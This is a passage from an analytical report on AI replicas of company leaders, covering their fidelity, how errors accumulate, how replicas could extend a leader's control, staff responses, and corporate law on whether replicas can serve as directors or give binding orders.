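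Research on chief executives has not yet compared replicas' answers with the executives' own. Garzon-Vico and colleagues built replicas of 181 heads of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, but none of the executives took the test of moral judgement, so the replicas were compared with ordinary participants in an earlier study. In a trial with 25 of the replicas, software first scored each executive's moral concerns from speeches, interviews and annual reports. Replicas given those scores reproduced most of them fairly well in a questionnaire. Replicas given only the source texts did not, even though the scores were derived from them. Giving a replica a founder's speeches may therefore be a poor way to reproduce the founder's values, or at least this software's estimate of them.

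The evidence that a model can reproduce a person's style is good. It is fairly good for survey answers and thin for decisions. No study here tests whether a replica of a chief executive makes the same decisions the executive later makes.

### Why leaders are a hard case

Leaders often keep their reasons private. A chief executive might close a factory because she distrusts its manager, but tell staff that demand has fallen. A replica trained on the announcement would close factories when demand falls and keep managers she would distrust.

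Leaders also use public statements to get what they want, so the statements may not reflect what they think. A chief executive who hopes to buy a rival cheaply has good reason to say she isn't interested. SMBC's use of remarks from management meetings should reduce this problem, but executives choose their words in meetings too. The finance chiefs in the survey had less reason to misrepresent their views, since nobody publishes their individual answers.

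Leaders also make too few major decisions to test a replica properly. Suppose a founder has made ten large acquisition decisions and the replica matches eight. The observed fidelity is 80%, but with ten cases the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval), which is a range from worse than a coin toss to nearly perfect. The founder's self-consistency is even harder to measure, because nobody can ask the founder to consider an acquisition afresh two weeks after deciding on it. The company therefore has no self-consistency rate by which to divide the replica's match rate.

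A replica can also diverge from the person when something happens after its information ends. Graham and colleagues checked their model on the survey for early 2020, with a cutoff of 14 February. The finance chiefs had little warning of the pandemic, and neither their ratings nor the model's showed a fall in optimism, so the model was faithful in that respect. A month later the finance chiefs knew about the pandemic, but a replica still limited to information from February would have kept recommending expansion.

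All these problems are worse after the leader's death, because nobody can check the replica against new answers from the leader. Dennett was alive when Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested their model of him, but he died in 2024, so nobody can repeat the test with new questions. The reviewers of Panasonic's AI Matsushita had no way to learn what Matsushita himself would have thought of an electric-car battery contract.

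A partial remedy is to hide the leader's last few years of decisions from the replica and have it predict them. But accounts of those decisions may be in the underlying model's general training data, so it could recall them without having captured the leader's judgement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) guards against this in its test on judges by withholding their names. It summarises each judge's past opinions as scores on 14 questions of legal philosophy, then has a model predict the judge's answer in another case from those scores and the facts. Withholding the name would work less well for a famous founder, whom a model could recognise from the facts alone.

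It would be better to test the replica while the leader is alive. The leader could write down decisions on a few hundred invented but realistic cases, and an independent examiner could compare them with the replica's. Anyone who plans to leave a trust to be guided by an AI they trained would have a particular reason to do this. The test would still cover only the kinds of case that somebody thought to invent.

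### How errors accumulate

A fidelity of 90% sounds high, and for a single piece of advice it may be enough. Over a series of decisions it is less impressive. If a replica has a 90% chance of matching the leader on each decision, and the chances are independent, the probability that it matches all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A replica that matches a leader's judgement on nine decisions out of ten has about a 12% chance of matching it on twenty decisions in a row, if its errors are independent. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. An odd opinion about a slide deck does little, but getting one in ten acquisition decisions wrong could ruin the business.

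Even a leader who repeats each of their own decisions 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of repeating all ten. The replica's normalised accuracy is 0.95 for one decision (0.90 ÷ 0.95) but 0.58 for all ten (0.35 ÷ 0.60), so a small shortfall on single answers can become a large one over a long series.

The assumption that the replica's errors are independent is probably false. If they all came from one flaw, they would occur together. In the extreme case, the replica would match all ten decisions 90% of the time and none the other 10%. Errors could also be spread so evenly that every set of ten decisions contained exactly one, and then the replica would never match all ten. With 90% fidelity on each decision, the chance of matching all ten can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

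In practice, a replica's errors probably cluster, given the pattern in the Columbia data. A replica that is too cautious about one acquisition will tend to be too cautious about the next. This raises the chance of a perfect run above 35%, but it also makes a long run of similar mistakes more likely, and a company can recover more easily from one missed acquisition than from ten.

A replica's mistakes also change which decisions it faces later. Suppose it sells a subsidiary that the founder would have kept. It must then decide how to spend the proceeds, a question the founder would never have faced, so fidelity becomes harder to define from then on. A living leader who reviews the replica's advice can stop this at the first mistake, but an unsupervised replica of a dead leader would continue making decisions from the company's new position.

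### A frozen replica or an updated one

A frozen replica keeps the same model, instructions and documents indefinitely. Its advantage is that people can trace its answers to things the original wrote or said. But it goes out of date. One of the Dennett model's answers described a book from 2003 as forthcoming. Experts on Dennett sometimes preferred answers from the model that were closer to his early work than his own answers were. So a replica built from a whole career may repeat opinions the leader has since abandoned, and people who know the leader's work well may find them convincing.

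Freezing a replica is also difficult because many run on an outside supplier's model, which the supplier may withdraw and replace with a newer one. The answers could then change even if the documents and instructions stayed the same. When Toubia and colleagues gave the same personal information to two different models, accuracy was 71.72% with one and 69.40% with the other. The averages are close, but individual answers could still differ between models.

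For a living leader, updating the replica is clearly better. Graham and colleagues found that their forecasts improved steadily as the model received more of a person's previous answers, so each new decision the leader makes or corrects should help. Leaders also change their minds, so a replica of a chief executive at 50 would predict her decisions less well at 60 if it were never updated. Park and colleagues measured how consistently people repeated their own answers after two weeks, and few people would repeat as many after ten years.

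After the leader dies, there are no new answers, so any updates to the replica must come from other sources. In the finance survey, the model received its earlier forecasts for each person alongside that person's real scores, which showed its past mistakes. For a dead leader, forecasts would keep accumulating with no real scores to correct them. If the builders added the replica's old answers to its documents, it would come to imitate itself.

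A compromise is to leave the leader's statements untouched and add only facts about the world, such as new laws, prices and technologies. This would stop a replica of Matsushita from advising Panasonic as though it were still 1989. But facts can change a person's values as well as their plans. A founder who opposed remote work in 2015 might have changed his mind after seeing his company manage without offices in 2020, or he might have become more opposed to it. Somebody has to decide which reaction the replica should assume, and in doing so adds their own judgement along with the facts, even if they don't intend to.

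A frozen replica is the more honest choice for a dead leader. It will be wrong about new things, but people can see how old its material is and discount its advice accordingly. An updated replica may well give better advice, but as the years pass, less of that advice comes from anything the leader thought, and no test would show when it has stopped being the leader's judgement.

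## How could a replica widen a living leader's control of an organisation?

A leader who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks has 180,000 working minutes a year. Divided equally among 79,000 employees, The Next Web's figure for Meta, that is about 2.3 minutes each, with none left for customers or investors. So leaders delegate, and the people they delegate to gain real authority over those decisions. A replica might apply the leader's judgement to decisions the leader has no time for.

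### The economics of a busy leader

The economist Luis Garicano explained company hierarchies as a way to save experts' time. In his theory, workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, so only the hardest reach the top (summarised in Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, *Transformative AI and Firms*, 2025). Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Early empirical research supports many of the theory's main predictions, according to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*.

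Suppose each of the 79,000 employees meets one problem a week that calls for the leader's judgement, and the leader needs five minutes for each. In a 60-hour week, the leader could handle 720 of them, or less than 1%. If a replica settled 95% as the leader would, 3,950 would remain, more than five times what the leader could handle. The company would still need other senior people, but the leader and the replica would together settle about 96% of the problems. The true gain in control would be smaller, because good managers already settle many problems as the leader would.

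In Garicano's theory, the only obstacles are limited time and knowledge. Aghion and Tirole's model, which separates formal from real authority, also includes subordinates' own aims. These aims make a large difference to what a replica can do for a leader.

### Answering questions

The simplest use of a replica is to let staff ask it questions, as Circle's employees do with Jeremy Allaire's. Employees get an answer at once, instead of guessing what the boss wants or asking a line manager who would also guess.

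Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI clones of managers. Because the participants were imagining the future, their stories are evidence of what people hope and fear. One manager imagined defining in advance which decisions her team could clear with her clone, which would alert her when a decision needed her personally. She thought this would make her team feel more empowered. The arrangement would also increase her reach, because the team would start checking with her clone on decisions it used to make alone.

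Another manager thought a leader's clone would carry more weight than a human assistant, who might distort the leader's message. But the people who build a replica can distort it too, as SMBC's experience suggests. One worker worried that junior staff would come to rely on a clone that was always available. If those staff never learned to make decisions themselves, the company might eventually have few people who could run it without the leader.

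### Reviewing work

Some teams at Uber present their work to "Dara AI", a staff-built replica of chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, before they present it to him (HRD, *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO*). The replica helps them adjust their slides and sharpen their delivery (Slashdot, *Uber Employees Have Built an AI Clone of Their CEO*). Khosrowshahi said the engineers wouldn't share the code with him, according to the news aggregator Briefly, so he apparently doesn't operate the replica himself.

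These rehearsals could increase or reduce his control. If a team drops a project because the replica correctly predicts he would dislike it, his control grows. But the team may instead keep the project and learn to describe it in terms he likes. He would then notice fewer of its faults, and the team would gain real authority at his expense. The public accounts mention slides and delivery, which suggests that teams use the rehearsals more to improve their pitches than their projects.

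A leader could instead require every proposal to pass the replica's review. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a cost. A subordinate works hard to find a good project because his own favourite may go ahead. If his superior overrules him more often, he has less reason to try. His best level of effort satisfies

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where E and e are again the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate know which project is best, b is what he gains from his own favourite, and g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort. As E rises, e falls.

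Aghion and Tirole don't specify a formula for the cost of effort, but a simple version with e = 1 − E gives concrete numbers. Suppose the superior from the earlier example, who properly investigates one proposal in five, gets a perfectly faithful replica that lets her investigate three in five at no cost. B is again the value to her of her favourite project, and α is how well her subordinates' preferences serve hers.

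| | Without the replica | With the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Superior knows the best project (E) | 20% | 60% |
| Subordinate knows the best project (e) | 80% | 40% |
| Superior decides | 20% | 60% |
| Subordinate has real authority | 64% | 16% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 16% | 24% |
| Superior's payoff if α = 0.5 | 0.52B | 0.68B |
| Superior's payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.78B | 0.74B |

The superior now decides three times as often, but more opportunities lapse because nobody has found a project worth doing. She still gets a better result than she would without the replica if her subordinates' aims fit hers poorly. If they fit well, the replica gives her more control but a slightly worse result.

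Aghion and Tirole find that, in a sense, the best organisations always keep their leaders overloaded, because a superior who is too busy to interfere encourages initiative. Leaders may disagree. Dessein and Holden cite experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep the right to decide. A leader who could review everything with little effort would probably review too much.

### Replacing middle managers

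Middle managers interpret the leader's orders and so decide much of what those orders mean in practice. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI could replace every middle manager. His example is Google, which has about 200,000 employees, including 30,000 middle managers. If its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, worked 60 hours a week, he would have 54 seconds a year for each employee, or six minutes for each middle manager.

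Patel imagines an "AI Sundar" whose attention depends only on how many chips Google gives it. Copies replace Google's 30,000 managers, plan every product, review every code change and handle all negotiations. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new, specialised ones. The copies don't pursue private aims or misunderstand the strategy, so a single mind can shape much more of what Google does. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone, because its decisions would matter so much.

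The argument about attention is convincing, because if another copy of a leader takes only computing time, the scarcity of attention behind Garicano's hierarchy largely disappears. Chatterji and colleagues add that experts struggle to explain their intuition to other people, while engineers can transfer what a model has learned by copying its weights to another machine.

The argument is weaker as a case for Pichai's personal control. Patel gives his rough picture only a 25% chance of being right and says the essay isn't about emulating existing people. His AI Sundar is a very capable AI that does Pichai's job, and its aims could differ from Pichai's. Google's shareholders might prefer one that simply made money. The speculative scenario *Looking back from 2041* describes companies with human boards and almost no human managers, without relying on a copied leader. Patel's company would extend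 Pichai's control only if the copies shared Pichai's aims and he stayed in charge of them.

If he managed both, he would be much harder to supervise. Patel expects a worse conflict between the AIs that run the company, which would know almost everything about it, and shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. A board that relied on the copies for its information would struggle to tell whether the leader was serving the company or himself. But a single company can't ignore its customers forever. Patel accepts that internal planning needs profits and losses to correct it, and that a very large firm could drift away from what customers want.

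Middle managers also reassure the people below them. In Aghion and Tirole's account, an owner may hand decisions to managers whose aims lie between hers and the workers', to commit herself to not hurting the workers too much. This makes the workers more willing to join and show initiative. A leader who replaced those managers with copies of herself would withdraw that commitment and might have to pay more to keep good staff.

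### Reporting what staff say

Most of what leaders hear comes through people who have reasons to make it sound better than it is. In The National's *Can AI avatars ensure that a CEO has eyes and ears everywhere?*, Chetan Dube and Yousef Khalili of the AI company Quant propose that chief executives send digital twins to meetings they can't attend. The twins would report back, and the chief executives would still make the decisions. Quant has an interest in the idea, but the mechanism is plausible. Even a replica that only answers questions can keep a leader informed if the leader reads its chats, as Delphi's chief executive can.

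Some people in Hu and colleagues' workshops welcomed this. One manager suggested that a clone could meet small groups before a general assembly and collect their most pressing concerns. A worker thought this would feel more like being listened to than a survey would. But another manager said workers might feel they had two bosses, one of them a cold version of their manager that "keeps asking endless questions".

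Staff may also say less once they know that the replica reports to the leader. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who can be overruled gives his superior useful information only if the share of his own benefit that he would still get from her favourite project is greater than his chance of finding a good project himself. If that chance is 80%, he keeps quiet unless her choice would give him more than 80% of what his own would. A subordinate with the formal right to decide can't be overruled, so he always gains from a better-informed superior. A leader with a reporting replica and a veto might therefore hear a great deal about minor matters but very little about the projects that staff most want to protect.

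### Do employees obey AI managers?

A replica extends a leader's control only if people act on what it tells them. Research on impersonal AI managers suggests that many would, at least while somebody is watching. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers about the AI systems they used. Five of them had systems that directed work or set the expected decision. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". But a crew member at a multinational chain said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspector nagged them, then went back to doing what they preferred.

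*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared human, AI and mixed management in an experiment with 382 workers. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. They reacted less emotionally to the AI's evaluation than to a person's. A leader could exploit this to push through unpopular decisions, though a replica with the leader's name and face might provoke some of the anger a human manager would.

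People's stated opinions of AI management are much less favourable than their behaviour under it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on an online work platform in which workers managed by AI did not differ significantly from those managed by humans in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. In a survey from the same research, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also describes five studies in which people managed by an algorithm felt lower in status and reported more negative emotions. By contrast, the workers in Dong and colleagues' experiment were calm, so the emotional effects probably depend on the setting.

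Reactions to replicas seem similar, though the evidence is weaker. In a LinkedIn poll reported in Carr's *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, 68% said an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel less connected, and 3% said more connected. Carr does not give the number of respondents. Given the gap between opinions and behaviour, the poll is weak evidence that staff would ignore a replica's instructions.

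Employees may be more willing to refuse an unethical order from an AI than from a human. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) lists a 2024 study by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott titled "Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors". If this carries over to replicas, staff would be more likely to hide a scandal if the leader asked them in person than if a replica did.

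Unlike these impersonal systems, a replica draws on the trust staff have in someone they know. Participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops expected people to be more open with a clone of a manager they already trusted, but they expected that trust to erode if the manager handed personal conversations to the clone. One worker asked of such a manager, "why would I respect you?" Similarly, in the Wade Test, a chief executive's employees gave lower ratings to answers they attributed to AI. None of these studies measured whether employees obey a replica of their own boss, and most of the experiments used short tasks in which nobody's career was at stake.

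### How a replica could weaken the leader

Staff can practise on a replica until they find out what it rewards. In one workshop story, a worker works out the goals of an AI boss called "Georgebot", manipulates it to win more money for his team, and then moves to another company with AI bosses to do the same. Employees manipulate human bosses too, but a human boss would become suspicious if an employee tried a hundred versions of the same request.

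A replica's mistakes also affect the whole company at once. Suppose 30,000 managers each misread the leader on 10% of questions, independently of one another. On any one question, about 3,000 get it wrong, and their departments stand out because the other 27,000 managers get it right. With a single replica that has the same error rate, every department gets the same one in ten questions wrong, so none acts differently in a way that would expose the mistake.

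A company depends on some knowledge that its leader never had. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita Electric, now Panasonic, were trying to build a home bread-making machine. Chatterji and colleagues recount that the dough kept baking unevenly, and that X-rays of loaves kneaded by machine and by an artisan baker didn't help. A replica of the company's founder could have told the engineers to persevere, but not how to knead the dough. Staff may lose this kind of practical knowledge if they consult the leader's replica instead of each other. Lee and colleagues found early signs of this: workers with AI managers missed the conversations in which they used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions.

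A replica may also give employees evidence to use against the leader. One worker in the workshops wanted a clone to keep a record of what the boss said on different days. A manager feared that a clone with a full memory would let people search everything he had ever said. In another manager's story, a team uses the clone while the person it copies is away, uncovers a series of mistakes and gets him demoted. A leader could prevent this by restricting what staff may ask, but a replica that doesn't explain the leader's criteria is less useful for spreading them.

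### What a replica adds to written policy

Much of the routine work that people imagine replicas doing doesn't require a replica. Managers and workers in the workshops suggested that clones could take over invoices, expense claims, leave requests and timesheets. An ordinary assistant with the company's written policy could approve these just as well, and an employee who disagreed with a decision could point to the rule.

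A replica could add more to a leader's control when she can't put her rules into words. Older software could automate only what someone could state as precise steps, as Chatterji and colleagues explain, while newer models can learn patterns from examples. A leader who can't explain why she rejects certain designs might still pass on her taste through 500 past rejections. The replica also carries her personal authority. Hu and colleagues argue that workers judge an impersonal system by whether its procedures are fair and predictable, but judge a clone by whether it speaks for their manager. One answer that sounds unlike her could therefore do more damage than a mistake by an ordinary assistant.

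Written policy also limits the leader, because staff can quote it back to her. With a replica instead, she could change her criteria without announcing it, or treat two similar cases differently without giving a reason. That would widen her discretion even if the replica usually gave the same answers as the policy.

To measure the difference, a company could give both systems the same requests and compare their answers with the leader's own. Suppose the policy settles 900 of 1,000 requests, and on the other 100 an ordinary assistant matches the leader 60 times and the replica 70 times. The replica would then bring ten more of the 1,000 decisions into line with the leader's wishes. Ten decisions about who gets promoted would add much more to the leader's control than ten about travel budgets.

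## Can a replica hold office, vote or give binding orders in a company?

In Delaware, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Australia, a replica can't be a company director or cast a director's vote. Employees have to obey it only if someone with authority over them has told them to. Founders can make some decisions depend on a replica's answer, mostly by binding the people who make those decisions. Several of these methods appear untested in court.

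### Who may be a director

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules matter well beyond the state. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so neither software nor another company can be a director.

The section on officers, such as the chief executive, contains no such requirement, so a board might give a replica the title of chief executive. The title would add little, because any power that a corporation delegates to an officer remains subject to the board's authority to manage the business.

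British sources appear to conflict on whether every director must be human. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director, and the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* say that companies and other legal persons may fill the remaining seats. But the government's online text of the Act includes section 156A, which bans directors who aren't natural persons. A note beside it dates its insertion to 4 March 2024 "for specified purposes", so a reader could easily assume the ban is in force.

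Britain's ban on companies serving as directors isn't yet in force. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought in only section 156B, which lets ministers make exceptions to the ban. The law firm Gateley also describes the ban as not yet in force in *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*. Companies House's timetable in *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, updated on 5 August 2026, sets no date for it. A British company can therefore appoint another company as a director if it also has a human director. It can't appoint a replica, because a replica isn't a legal person.

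Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires members of the management and supervisory boards to be natural persons with full legal capacity. France's Commercial Code allows a company to be a director, but it must name a permanent representative, who carries the same civil and criminal liability as a director. Australian directors must be individuals aged at least 18, as Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, noted in a lecture published as *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

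Suppose a British company names a replica as its fifth director anyway. The four human directors split evenly over a merger, the replica "votes" in favour, and the chair has no casting vote. The motion fails because only two of the four valid votes support it. The *Companies Act 2006* validates the acts of a person whose appointment turns out to be defective, but it probably wouldn't validate the replica's vote, because a replica isn't a person.

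### Voting by proxy and delegating judgement

Directors of Delaware companies can't vote by proxy, which would seem to prevent a human director from keeping the seat and letting a replica do the work. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on the question in *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co* (1915), a dispute between two factions in a small company. One faction relied on the minutes of a board meeting, which a director named Waples had signed although he hadn't attended. The court refused to count him as present. It held that a director can't vote by proxy "because his personal judgment is necessary", and that the other directors are entitled to his voice as well as his vote. California law is less clear. The state's general corporation statute doesn't expressly address the question, according to *May directors vote by proxy*, although its statutes for non-profit corporations ban the practice.

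Delaware directors may now attend meetings by telephone or video if all participants can hear one another. An avatar speaking for an absent director would not meet this condition, because the director would hear nothing.

The Delaware Code leaves one narrow opening. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, and a director can arrange for her consent to take effect later, when some event occurs. A director about to have surgery could perhaps consent to a particular loan on condition that her replica approves the final interest rate. But the consent must take effect within 60 days, and she can revoke it until it does. She must also still be a director when it takes effect, so it would lapse if she died first.

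British companies can allow a director to appoint an alternate, and a French director can authorise a fellow director to vote at a particular meeting. Both arrangements need another person. Members of a German supervisory board can't hand their duties to anyone else. An absent member can have someone deliver a written vote, but that person has no say in the decision.

Shareholders have more freedom. Delaware lets them authorise "another person" to vote their shares for three years, or longer if the proxy says so, according to Justia's *2012 Delaware Code* (2012). A replica doesn't qualify as a person, but a human proxy could promise to vote as the replica advises. An ordinary shareholder also has no duty to exercise independent judgement for the company's benefit, so she can ask a replica how to vote and follow its advice.

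Australian directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concluded that they can't delegate to AI, because it isn't a person. He was less definite about a director who delegates to a manager who then uses AI. The director is responsible for what the manager does unless the director reasonably believed the manager to be reliable and competent. Bell asked whether this means competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. He also asked whether giving a task to someone who simply passes it to AI amounts to delegating to the AI.

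Relying on advice raises a similar problem. Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on an employee or expert was reasonable, but only if the director independently assessed the advice. Bell doubted that directors can do this when nobody can trace how an AI reached its answer. He suggested that boards require managers to disclose where their reports used AI and how they checked its output. Directors who trusted a founder may also assume that the founder's replica is just as competent. Bell made his remarks in a lecture rather than a judgment, and he deliberately left many questions open because they might come before him in court.

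### When a replica's words bind the company

Agency law determines when one person, the agent, can bind another, the principal. An agent has actual authority if the principal has given permission to act, and apparent authority if the principal has led an outsider to believe that permission exists. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent, so what a company's software does can still bind the company.

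Suppose a chief executive's replica tells an engineer to cancel a supplier's contract. If she has told staff to treat its answers as her own, the engineer has received an order. If she introduced it as a way to test ideas, he has received only an opinion, and he could be at fault for acting on it without checking.

A supplier's rights depend on how the company has behaved towards the supplier. A replica can't create apparent authority by saying that it can make deals. But if the company connects the replica to its purchasing system and honours the replica's first ten deals with the supplier, the supplier has good reason to rely on the eleventh. A company that wants to avoid this should tell outsiders that the replica can't make commitments, and then refuse to honour any it makes.

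In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than under the law of agency.

An agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. The agent acts with the principal's consent and under the principal's control, and a dead person cannot withdraw consent or correct the agent. The principal's property also passes to other people, who should be free to choose their own agents. A durable power of attorney, however, can continue while the principal is incapacitated. A person who holds one could therefore vote an unconscious founder's shares on the advice of the founder's replica, but would lose that power when the founder died.

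A company doesn't die with its chief executive, and the Delaware Code gives corporations perpetual succession unless their charters limit it. A chief executive who hires a manager or signs a contract usually does so for the company, so the manager keeps the job after her death. If the board left her replica connected to the purchasing system, its deals could also continue to bind the company. Their legal force would come from the company and its board, which could disconnect the replica at any time. This supports the operator hypothesis, because the replica's authority would no longer depend on the dead chief executive, though it might still sound like her.

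### A company that follows the replica

Where companies can be directors, a founder could create a holding company whose constitution requires it to vote as the replica advises, then have the main company appoint it to the board. This would not work in Delaware, which allows only human directors. It is possible in France and, for now, in Britain, but people would still have to carry out the replica's advice. In France, the person representing the holding company on the board would be personally liable for following a reckless instruction and so would have a strong reason to refuse.

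A British holding company, like the main company, must have at least one human director. According to Companies House, if the government brings in its planned restrictions, a company will be able to serve as a director only if all its own directors are human and have verified their identity, and overseas companies won't be able to serve. A founder could add more companies to the chain, but there would still be a person at the end who could decline to follow the replica.

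A limited liability company (LLC) can give a replica more control than a corporation can. Its members set most of its rules in an operating agreement, and Delaware lets them appoint another company as manager and waive most of the manager's duties of care and loyalty. The agreement could require the manager to follow a replica's instructions. An LLC can't sit on the board of a Delaware corporation, but it can own enough shares to elect the board, which may be more useful to the founder than a seat.

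A recent dispute shows a weakness in this plan. Two managers of an LLC had agreed to vote "in the same manner" as its founder, Phillip McNeill. When he decided to remove them, he signed the written consent for himself and for them. The court held the removal invalid, as the law firm McCarter & English explained in *Ropko v. McNeill* (2026). The managers' promise to vote with McNeill did not give him the power to cast their votes. A manager who had promised to follow a replica would likewise have to sign each decision personally. If the manager refused, somebody would have to go to court.

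After the founder's death, it could be hard to find someone to enforce the manager's obligation. The LLC's members would be the most likely to have the right to sue, and by then they might be the founder's heirs. If they disliked the replica's advice, they could ignore the manager's breach or amend the agreement. A founder who wanted the obligation to last would need to give the right to enforce it to someone with a reason to do so.

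### A charter that depends on the replica's answer

A corporation's charter is its founding document, and it overrides its bylaws. Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code allows most charter terms to depend on facts outside the charter, if the charter clearly and explicitly explains how those facts affect the terms. These facts can include any event, such as a decision by a person or body.

A founder could therefore try a clause that bars the company from selling its newspaper unless a named version of the founder's replica approves. The replica doesn't need legal personality, because its answer is an event on which the clause depends, like a credit rating or a share price. This route gives the replica's answer the most direct legal effect of any.

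The clause would have to be very precise. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so suppose the replica would approve a particular sale on 30% of attempts. If the board could ask five times, and the answers were independent, the chance of getting at least one approval would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The founder would have intended a veto, but a board that kept asking would get approval about five times in six. The clause would need to specify that only the first answer counts. It would also have to fix the question, the accompanying documents and who submits them, because a management team that wanted to sell could describe the sale favourably. And it would need to set out what happens if the supplier withdraws the model, or the company might never be able to sell the newspaper.

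Even a well-written charter clause works better as a veto than as a way to run the company, since somebody has to propose a sale before the replica can block it. The charter can't contain terms contrary to Delaware law, and a court might object if the clause left the board with almost nothing to decide. The directors and shareholders could also amend the charter. The founder could make this harder by requiring a larger majority, but that would also make it harder to remove a replica that was giving bad advice.

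Delaware also allows a charter to transfer some of the board's powers to another "person or persons". A replica isn't a person, but an LLC arguably is, and its manager could be obliged to follow the replica. The requirement that directors be human doesn't expressly apply to those who receive powers this way. A court might accept this arrangement or see it as an attempt to evade that requirement.

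### A shareholder agreement

A founder may prefer a contract to a charter clause because a contract doesn't need a shareholder vote. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code allows a corporation to promise a shareholder that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with the approval of particular "persons or bodies". The shareholder has to give something in return, and the board sets the minimum.

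Delaware added section 122(18) after a dispute about an agreement that gave Ken Moelis, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, the right to approve many of the board's decisions. The Court of Chancery ruled against the agreement in February 2024, and the section took effect that August. In January 2026, the state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the shareholder had waited almost ten years to sue, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the founder's rights were valid.

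Delay mattered because the court treated the challenged terms as voidable at most. The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* confirms that a voidable term can survive if shareholders take too long to object, whereas a void term can never be made valid. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), the test for a void term in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* is whether the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing. Shareholders who object to a replica's role in such an agreement would be wise to sue early.

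A living founder with approval rights could easily use a replica to help exercise them. The founder might read the replica's analysis of each request before replying, or let it draft the reply. If the founder stopped reading the drafts before they were sent, the replica would in practice be a delegate, but the company's records would show only the founder's consent.

An agreement meant to outlast the founder would have to name somebody else to give approval, such as a committee that had promised to follow the replica. It could also prohibit an action unless the replica approved it. But no term is enforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful in a charter, so although an agreement is easier to create than a charter clause, it doesn't give the replica any power that a charter couldn't.

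### AI observers and AI board members

A board can invite a replica to its meetings. It would have no vote, so the rules on directors would not apply. In 2024, International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi appointed an AI called Aiden Insight as a board observer, and the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed an AI adviser called Alice Ing. Lloyds Banking Group has begun testing an AI tool in its boardroom. Bell says executives mainly use it to prepare for meetings. None of these systems imitates a particular person.

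A founder's replica might have more influence as an observer than a general assistant would, especially over directors the founder chose. If the founder operates it, it could also report what the directors say when the founder is absent. Bell warned that AI recordings could inhibit board discussion and might later have to be disclosed in court. Directors might respond by settling sensitive matters before the meeting.

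Companies often exaggerate the status of such systems. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, put an algorithm called Vital on its board in 2014. Bana and Julka (2026) write in *The rise of AI board members* that Vital earned voting rights on investments, but Bell describes it as an observer without a vote. Bell's account fits better with company law. Both accounts could be true in a sense if the human directors had agreed among themselves not to invest without Vital's approval.

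Kazakhstan went further in 2025, when it appointed an AI as an independent, voting member of the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, according to Bana and Julka. They don't explain the legal basis for the vote or give an example of a decision the AI's vote changed. The appointment shows that a government can give software a formal role. It also matters who operates the system, because if the fund's managers choose the AI's data and instructions, they have gained influence over a vote on the board meant to supervise them.

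Some American legislators want to ban such appointments. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI legal personhood and bar it from serving as an officer, director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469*. A House committee held hearings on the bill on 21 October and 4 November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*, 2025). There is no sign that it has become law, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026. A Missouri bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contains a similar ban.

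Such laws would make little difference to boards whose members must already be human. They would matter more for officers and LLC managers, where the rules are looser. But they would generally not govern the internal affairs of companies incorporated in other states. Neither bill's ban on holding office would stop a human director from asking a replica what to do and then doing it.

### A board that always obeys

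The simplest way to get around the rules is to have a human board do whatever the replica recommends. The directors hold the meetings, cast the votes and sign the documents, so each decision looks valid. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors keep formal authority, while the replica's recommendations determine the outcome.

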